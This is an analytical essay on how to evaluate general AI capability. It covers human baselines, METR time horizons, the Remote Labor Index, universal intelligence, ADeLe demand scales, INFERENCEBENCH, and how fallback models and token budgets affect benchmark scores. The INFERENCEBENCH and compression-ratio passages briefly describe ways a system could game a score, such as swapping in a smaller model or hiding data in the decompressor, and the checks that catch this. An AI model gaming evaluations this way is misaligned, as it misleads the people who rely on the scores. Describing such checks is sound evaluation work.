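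Burnell and colleagues propose a reference group made up of a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They chose this group because real work draws on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. In the example above, the group is much closer to the median adult who scores 50 than to the specialist who scores 85. A system could therefore beat most of the sample in every faculty and still be worse than a professional at any particular job.

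The profile is also easy to misread. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the sample, as Burnell and colleagues say, but only on one faculty at a time. If the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would fall below the median on all of them, so nearly everyone would beat a system just above the median on at least one faculty. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the share of people below the median on all ten would be larger than that, but still well under half.

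So far the framework is a plan, and its published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and nobody has yet shown how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work. Tools also make it harder to test a single faculty. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fair, but the quiz still doesn't test memory.

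*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification psychologists built over decades by studying which test scores rise and fall together in people. The list overlaps with DeepMind's on reasoning and memory, but it has separate entries for mathematics, reading and writing, and speed, which DeepMind would measure separately from its ten faculties. Fourati's averages used scores under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a total of 57%, a point lower than Fourati did, with full marks for mathematics.

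These scores are shares of a checklist, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of well-educated adults. Many such adults would probably score below 100%. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of a particular pose in classical sculpture, and few people know all three. A perfect score may therefore be a higher standard than the definition sets, and testing a sample of well-educated adults on the whole checklist would show how much higher.

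Another risk of borrowing human tests is that a high score may not indicate the same broad ability in a system as it does in a person. Recalling a string of digits is a useful test of people because those who do it well also tend to do well on other memory tasks, but a computer program can store digits perfectly and have no other memory skill. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by testing several narrow skills within each ability. However, the skill groupings still come from correlations among people, and a model's skills may group differently.

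### Time horizons and their faults

To measure time horizons, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to complete software tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve of success against human time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve,

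P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model should succeed on half of two-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The curve describes an average over tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

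A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, so the horizon does not cover every kind of two-hour task. The people who set the times have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task with little context. They are a good stand-in for a new hire or a freelancer, but an employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

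In 2026 the best models exceeded the range that METR's task suite could measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate the human time for many of them because it had no reliable measurement. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

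Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's November update to its suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks that a program can check may therefore be a poor guide to progress on tasks that call for judgement. This fits Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

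The human times are a weak point even for shorter tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are for the group as a whole. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the recorded times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

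The rate of growth is more reliable. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, if METR tends to give its longest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and horizons are growing faster than they appear to. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

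METR's revisions also suggest that horizons are good for broad comparisons but poor for exact ones. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite in January, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting its statistical model had cut recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

The same proportional increase in human time can also add different amounts of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. It therefore rose much less from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in time.

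The largest discrepancy concerns work outside the suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam took these horizons from an extrapolation based on the models' ECI scores, not from METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. It is believable that horizons are shorter on internal work, because METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

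### Comparing finished freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests the messier work directly by giving AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges rate the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

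A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence of progress on this kind of work. It is harder to say how far 41.3% is from a professional's level. If the judges never called a tie, a second freelancer of equal skill would win only about half the comparisons, so a system could match professionals and score around 50%. With many ties, the same system would score much higher. Having other freelancers repeat a sample of the projects would supply the missing human baseline and show how much professionals differ.

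The pass mark does not show how serious each failure is, since a video with one bad cut and a file that will not open both count as zero. Freelance projects also tend to be self-contained, so the index is less informative about jobs that depend on colleagues or years of knowledge about one company. Burnell and colleagues see such tests as a complement to ability profiles, because realistic projects help to predict economic effects and profiles can help to explain why a system fails.

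### Calibrating scores to the world population

Each of these designs uses a different reference group, which makes their results hard to combine. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose a common one, the whole world population. If a share p of all people could solve an item, its difficulty level is

L = −log_B(p),

where B, the base, is the factor by which the share of successful people falls at each level. With B = 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve is at level 2. A system's level in each ability would then show how rare its skill is among people. The base has to fit the ability. Existing scales assumed a base of 10 throughout, but the team's estimates ranged from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for the sheer volume of work in a task.

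No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer a question correctly. They give a model the question, a description of the people who answered it, and those people's success rate. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international school survey could work out a man's walking speed from a formula about his footprints. The model has to allow for adults who have forgotten their algebra and for people who never went to school.

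The team tested a smaller version of this step, for which it knew the answers. Five language models saw the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and predicted the rate for the full sample. A simple alternative is to assume that the full sample did exactly as well as the subgroup:

| Test | Average error, simple assumption | Average error, language models | Correlation with true rates, simple assumption | Correlation with true rates, language models |
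|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning puzzles) | 6.8 points | 3.0–4.3 points | 0.95 | 0.92–0.98 |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 12.9 points | 12.1–16.4 points | 0.83 | 0.53–0.71 |

The two methods did not use exactly the same samples, so small differences mean little. On the reasoning puzzles, the language models clearly reduced the error. On the school tests, their errors were similar to or larger than those of the simple assumption, and they were worse at identifying which questions people find hard.

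The school results also varied by country. The correlation between the predictions and the true rates was 0.59 in a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but 0.02 in another group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a useful measure of cultural distance. It is also a serious problem for a world scale, because most people live outside the countries where the method worked.

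Extrapolating to the whole world is harder than the tested step, and there are no known answers to check the results against. On the reasoning puzzles, one model's world estimates differed from the sample's success rates by 17 percentage points on average and another's by 34, so the two models must have differed from each other by at least about 17 points on average. The logarithm magnifies errors on hard items. If 1% of people can solve an item and the model estimates 4%, that three-point error lowers the item from level 2 to level 1.4. The method looks promising for adjusting between similar groups, but it cannot yet support a claim about how a system compares with humanity.

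Even with perfect estimates, the choice of reference group would be open to question. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that outperforming most of the world population is less impressive than it sounds, because that population includes babies and people with dementia.

### The objection that "human" names no fixed reference

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level intelligence" cannot define anything precisely. People differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine their abilities. Even with a fixed reference group, people would be a poor model of generality, because they are good at what their surroundings demand and fail at tasks that are trivial for machines, such as arithmetic with very large numbers.

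The first part of the argument is right that "human-level" has no definite meaning on its own, as the system that scores 60 shows. It does not rule out a claim such as "the system outscored 75% of 500 adults with an upper secondary education on these tasks, with the same tools and time", which has a definite meaning and which another team could check. Majumdar's own remedy is similar, requiring claims about AGI to name the tasks, the measure of performance and the resources allowed.

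Romero and colleagues answer that a unit of measurement can be arbitrary, like the metre, as long as everyone uses the same one. This works for comparing two systems, but it does not settle where "human-level" begins on the scale, which is what people usually argue about. That threshold depends on the decision being made. A hospital that wants to replace a specialist's second opinion should compare the system with specialists, even if the system beats nearly everyone else.

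The second part of Majumdar's argument is harder to answer. A human baseline lets evaluators compare a system with people on the chosen tasks, but it doesn't establish that those tasks cover everything general capability should include. DeepMind's list and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list both start from what psychologists have found worth measuring in people.

### Where human comparison runs out

Once a system outscores everyone in the sample, its percentile stops rising. Two systems could both beat all 500 adults even if one solved twice as many of the remaining problems as the other. The best score in the sample is also a poor guide to the best that people can do. Burnell and colleagues set their highest example profile at the 99th percentile partly because a maximum's margin of error is hard to estimate, and they say that even this result would need further scrutiny. In Hendrycks and colleagues'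 score, each ability is worth at most 10%, so a system gains nothing from knowledge beyond what the checklist tests. Time horizons have a similar limit, because nobody can time a person on a problem that no person has solved.

Some abilities have no human counterpart. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. Almost any working system, good or bad, would outperform close to 100% of people at these. To tell such systems apart, an evaluator needs a scale that does not depend on people, although researchers dispute whether such a scale can measure intelligence itself.

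## Choosing tasks that need no human yardstick, and mixing the two kinds

A task is human-agnostic if evaluators can score it and interpret the score without knowing how well any person has done or could do. Automatic grading alone does not make a task human-agnostic. A program can mark a general-knowledge quiz, but a score of 74% is hard to interpret without knowing what other test-takers get. If a system makes a program ten times faster, the result is clear without such a comparison, because the same work now takes a tenth of the time.

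Using a human grader does not make a task human-relative. A mathematician's verdict that a proof is valid does not depend on whether the mathematician, or anyone else, could have written it.

### Hard cases

**A machine-checked proof** is human-agnostic because the checker accepts or rejects it by fixed rules. An evaluator may choose a famous open problem because people have failed to solve it, but that failure doesn't affect the checker's verdict. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

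A measured speed-up is a program's old running time divided by its new one. A person probably wrote the original program, but the evaluator uses it only as a fixed baseline that anyone can rerun. If the evaluator instead hires an engineer to optimise the program for two hours and uses the result as the standard, the task becomes human-relative.

A compression ratio also needs no human yardstick, even if people wrote the text in the file. The evaluator has to add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file, because a system could otherwise hide the whole file in the program and appear to compress the file to almost nothing.

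**A game against another program** also needs no human yardstick, but the result depends heavily on the opponent. A system might win 90% of its games against one chess program and none against another, so the report has to name the opponent's version and settings. Ratings from a pool of programs shift as the pool changes, and they become relative to humans if human players anchor the scale.

A "superhuman" threshold doesn't meet the definition of human-agnostic, because showing that a system solves a puzzle faster than the best person requires a human record. A human-agnostic result would be "solves the puzzle in 40 seconds."

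People still choose the task in all these cases. A suite of 100 theorems provides no evidence about writing ability, however objective the proof checker is, and whoever picks the theorems can favour one system over another.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove even the choice of tasks by including every task that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and they measure it as

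Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is about one in a thousand at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20.

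By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It earns almost no reward outside chess, and chess gets little weight because it is complex. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this preference for simplicity as a basis for the definition.

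Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random environments and weighting the agent's score in each by the length of the program that produced the environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged that building a practical test is not straightforward.

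A good approximation would still depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages can change K by a fixed number of bits, and a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents, but they concede it can change the ranking.

The weights also make the measure a poor guide for a buyer. If an office task takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is 2^(−1000), so a system could fail at it completely with no visible effect on its score.

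### Chollet's objection and the reply

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a human frame of reference is necessary. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm can therefore do better than chance only on some range of problems, and a measure of intelligence has to specify that range.

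Chollet argues that people are specialists too. They are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well but are practically helpless with four-dimensional ones. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not survive on Venus. He concludes that researchers should measure AI against human intelligence, because the tasks that matter to people are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully.

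The theorem alone does not refute Legg and Hutter. It assumes that every problem counts equally, but they give simple environments more weight. Chollet himself notes that the problems found in our universe are not an even sample of all possible ones. His case therefore rests mainly on the practical claim about which tasks we can assess.

Researchers in universal psychometrics, a field that aims to measure people, animals and machines on the same scales, reject Chollet's conclusion. One reason is that human tests may measure something different in machines. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, question the assumption that a program has human-level intelligence if it can solve the problems in human intelligence tests. Chollet would accept this point. He notes that people need general abilities to learn to play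 chess well, but a chess program doesn't.

Another reason is that difficulty can be measured without human results. In one experiment, researchers asked 48 people to complete letter series like those in intelligence tests. They calculated each item's difficulty from the length and running time of the programs that could produce the series. People tended to fail more often on items with higher calculated difficulty.

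I think the reply is right about the scale of measurement but does not refute Chollet's point about the range of tasks. An evaluator can choose tasks because people care about them and still score them in seconds, bytes or valid proofs.

Chollet also warns that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or extra training data, which applies to both kinds of task. He designed his ARC puzzles to prevent this by requiring only basic knowledge that people probably have from birth, such as the idea that objects persist.

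### How evenly success falls off with difficulty

Universal psychometrics also offers a way to measure how general a system is without comparing it with other systems. It starts from the plot of success against difficulty that Dhar and colleagues recommend, and evaluators calculate two quantities from it. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. H is the average difficulty of the successes, with every difficulty level counted equally. Then

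spread = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)) and generality = 1 / spread.

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, H is exactly half of Ψ, so the spread is zero and generality has no limit. The following three systems have the same capability on tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Tasks solved | Ψ | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up to 5, none above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | unlimited |
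| All up to 4, half from 4 to 6, none above | 5 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

All three solve 50% of the tasks, but a user can predict the first system's failures from difficulty alone, while difficulty alone is no help in predicting the third's. The measure can also reveal a missing ability that nobody thought to label. A system that fails every spatial task will fail some easy ones, which lowers the left end of its curve. On the letter series, for example, two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns solved some hard items but missed easy ones with other patterns, and they had lower generality than most people.

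The generality measure is only as good as its difficulty scale. When researchers tested rats on remembering up to 72 odours, most rats did about as well with many odours as with few, so they scored low on generality. Their memory may be patchy, or the number of odours may not be what makes the task hard. The measure is also independent of humans only if the difficulty scale is, so basing difficulty on how many people fail each item would make it human-relative.

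### Rating what each task demands

A single difficulty scale doesn't show which ability a system lacks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use 18 scales in a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has three steps:

1. **Rate each task's demands.** A language model, GPT-4o, rates every question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, following a written rubric with examples. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved in her absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong.
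2. **Fit an ability profile.** The evaluators run a model on all the questions. For each ability, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and fit an S-curve of success against demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
3. **Predict success on new tasks.** A small statistical classifier learns from the ratings and the model's past results, then estimates its chance of success on a new question from the ratings alone.

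The study rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its fitted ability would stay at 4.3. An ability score therefore depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions than average accuracy does.

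Zhou and colleagues compared the classifier with a language model they had trained to predict success from the text of each question. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates.

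| Source of the new questions | AUROC, demand ratings | AUROC, trained language model | Calibration error, demand ratings | Calibration error, trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 point | 4 points |
| Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 points | 8 points |
| Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 4 points | 12 points |

The demand ratings helped most on unfamiliar material, where a buyer most needs a prediction. Once the ratings existed, training the classifier for one model took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

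The method worked less well for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, partly because the battery had few questions hard enough to make o1 fail. Current models are far stronger than o1, so this version would probably predict their failures even less accurately. It also covers only text and leaves out the long, interactive tasks that agents now perform.

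The ratings can expose problems in a suite before anyone runs a system on it. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with those the benchmarks appeared to measure. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine of the benchmarks. These figures depend on the team's own rubrics and criteria, but they are still a good reason not to fill in a table of abilities from the names of benchmarks.

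Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, ADeLe's scales do not depend on which other AI models were tested, but they still depend partly on human ability. As a rule of thumb, the designers expected about one person in ten to solve a question at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 4.

### A benchmark with no maximum score

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) gives AI agents an open-ended engineering task. Each agent has two hours and one graphics processor to make a small language model answer requests as quickly as possible. It can use any software but must leave behind a working server. The score is the geometric mean of the server's speed-ups on four kinds of workload, relative to a basic implementation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

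A speed-up is easy to fake by making the model worse. The server must therefore keep at least 95% of the original accuracy on 500 exam questions, and a second AI agent looks for cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model. A run that fails either check, or leaves no working server, counts as a speed-up of 1.

| Method | Speed-up over PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Automated search over settings, also two hours | 11.53 |
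| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 |
| vLLM, a standard serving program, with default settings | 4.05 |
| Basic PyTorch implementation | 1.00 |

The best agent's result could correctly be reported as 8 times the speed of PyTorch, twice the speed of vLLM, or 70% of the speed that a simple search achieved. A scale that doesn't depend on human performance still needs a sensible reference point, and the strongest low-effort alternative is usually the most informative. With many simultaneous requests, vLLM's default settings gave a speed-up of 49, while the best agent averaged 34, so the agents would have done better to use the defaults.

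The search also helps with Chollet's worry that skill can come from prior knowledge or training data rather than general ability. Agents used vLLM in 169 of 180 runs and typically tried only one set of non-default settings. Much of their speed-up came from knowing about vLLM, and the search shows how much more speed it could provide.

The score combines speed with reliability, because only 117 of the 180 runs passed both checks. Claude Opus 4.7 came thirteenth of 15 with a speed-up of 2.25. Readers cannot tell from that number whether its servers were slow or its runs often failed, so the pass rate belongs next to the speed-up. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and the scale allows them to score higher.

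### A procedure for mixing the two kinds

Most claims about general capability need both kinds of task, since comparisons with people cannot separate systems that outscore everyone in the sample. An evaluator can combine them as follows:

1. **Write the claim first.** Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is. If a task requires several skills at once, a failure shows that at least one is missing. If any one of the skills would be enough, a failure suggests that the system lacks all of them.
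2. **List the abilities that the claim requires** before looking at the available benchmarks. A published list, such as the 14 abilities in Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, can help to catch omissions.
3. **Fill in a grid** with a row for each ability and a column for each kind of yardstick.
4. **Mark the empty cells.** An empty cell means that nobody has tested the ability in that way, so it should not count as zero or disappear from the report.
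5. **Keep the two kinds of score in separate columns**, in their original units.
6. **Publish any weights** used for an overall score, and report how far other reasonable weights would change the ranking.

Suppose that a research institute wants to know whether system X or system Y would be more useful to its scientists. For the human-relative column, 200 professionals take the same tests as the systems. The results are invented:

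| Ability | Professionals outscored by X | Professionals outscored by Y | Human-agnostic result, X | Human-agnostic result, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 85% | 20 of 100 theorems proved | 40 of 100 theorems proved |
| Programming | 80% | 75% | 2× speed-up | 4× speed-up |
| Report writing | 70% | 65% | not tested | not tested |
| Learning from feedback | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

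X averages 80 to Y's 75 in the human-relative column, but Y proves twice as many theorems and writes code that runs twice as fast. This can happen if X makes fewer mistakes on ordinary professional problems while Y does better on very hard ones.

An overall score requires a common scale. If each theorem proved is worth one point and each doubling of speed is worth 25, X averages 22.5 on the human-agnostic column and Y averages 45. With the two columns weighted equally, Y leads by 60 to 51, which reverses their previous ranking.

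Y stays ahead as long as the human-agnostic column has more than about 18% of the weight. The conversion of speed-ups into points was arbitrary, and if a doubling is worth only 12.5 points, the threshold rises to about 24%. Y therefore leads across a wide range of weights, but loses its lead if the column is left out.

The separate columns are more useful to the institute than either total. X looks better for routine analysis and reports, and Y for proofs and faster code. Neither system has shown that it can learn from feedback, so the institute would have to test that ability or leave it out of the claim.

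## Fixing the tested system and disclosing what its results cost

The comparison between systems X and Y is fair only if both ran under the same conditions. Y's lead in proofs would mean little if Y had ten times as many tokens for each theorem, or if another model took over whenever Y refused a question. Evaluators should therefore fix the following before the first run and publish them with the scores:

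| What to fix | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, the provider, and any safeguard that blocks requests or passes them to another model |
| Scaffold | Its name and version, its tools and instructions, its time limits, and what it does when the model's input is full |
| Effort setting | The name of the setting and, if the developer gives it, the number of reasoning tokens it allows |
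| Token budget | The limit per attempt, which kinds of token it counts, and how many attempts reached it |
| Attempts | The number of separate runs per task, the number of answers allowed in each run, and which answer counts |
| Feedback | What the system learns after it submits an answer |
| Prices | The price of each kind of token, and the total cost including failed runs |
| Date | When the runs took place and when the prices applied |

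Evaluators do not control everything in this table. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers replace the weights behind a model's name without notice. The date may then be the only way to tell which model ran.

Two testers can also get different results from what looks like the same system. In September 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a score of 91.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Another testing company, Vals AI, reported 85.0% in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Differences in scaffold or time limits could explain most of the six-point gap, and chance could explain some of it.

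### One name, two models

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how unclear it can be which system was tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model for vetted partners, but adds classifiers that flag attempts to copy the model and requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or frontier AI work. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier and less capable model, and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they turn on this fallback.

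The switch can happen in the middle of a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials and worked on them to the end, so Fable 5's score of 84.3% reflects the work of two models. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Averaging these in proportion to the trials gives 86.9%, so the combination did worse than the separate scores would suggest. This may be partly because the flagged tasks are harder than the others, because Opus 4.8 does worse when continuing another model's half-finished work, or because of chance.

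Testers reported the mixture in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a single blended score, 64.9 on its index of ten benchmarks, and disclosed that Opus 4.8 had stepped in on about 8% of tasks. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Vals AI's index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but lowered accuracy on the GPQA science questions from 93.2% to 55.6%, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days.

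Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, where fallback was especially common, allow a fuller breakdown. Other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Tasks counted | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 262, including fallback answers | 60 | 22.9% |
| All 262, with fallback counted as failure | 28 | 10.7% |
| The 67 that Fable 5.1 handled alone | 28 | 41.8% |

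The first score applies to customers who turn the fallback on, and the second to those who leave it off. The third comes closest to measuring the model's own ability, but it covers only tasks that the classifiers let through, which may be easier or harder than the rest. To compare another model with it, an evaluator would have to score that model on the same 67 tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reports this kind of comparison for Fable 5. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the same tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

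The mixture also depends on the scaffold. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on one biology benchmark the model refused 49.3% of the time with one scaffold and 16.8% with another.

The system behind a model's name can also change over time, so the name alone may not identify which system a score describes. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for a while and then released it again with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the second release scored 54.8% on a software-engineering benchmark, about ten points below the first. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from production data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On a benchmark of professional services, both releases scored about 43%.

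### What a larger token budget adds

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines how much scores depend on inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. It used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

The main experiment covered three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted 398 tasks from five benchmarks, with five runs per task without feedback and five with it, or 23,880 runs in all. A run worked as follows:

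1. The system received a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.
2. Whenever its input passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier steps and continued from the summary.
3. It could submit up to 999 answers. Without feedback, it learned only that the answer had been saved. With feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one.
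4. A second model stopped the run after three answers in a row that meant the same thing.

A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first column of gains compares the top of the usual published budget range with the study's budget. The next compares the first answer in a run with the best of all its answers. The last shows the gain from splitting the study's budget among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeds.

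| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers | Gain from ten separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
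| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

These gains overlap, so adding them would count some successes twice. HealthBench normally gives partial credit, but in its last two figures any score above the median counts as a pass.

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little with a larger budget, probably because their usual budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even though its usual budget was small, so scores from a small budget do not always understate ability. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. FrontierMath also had only 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

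Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the system was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success.

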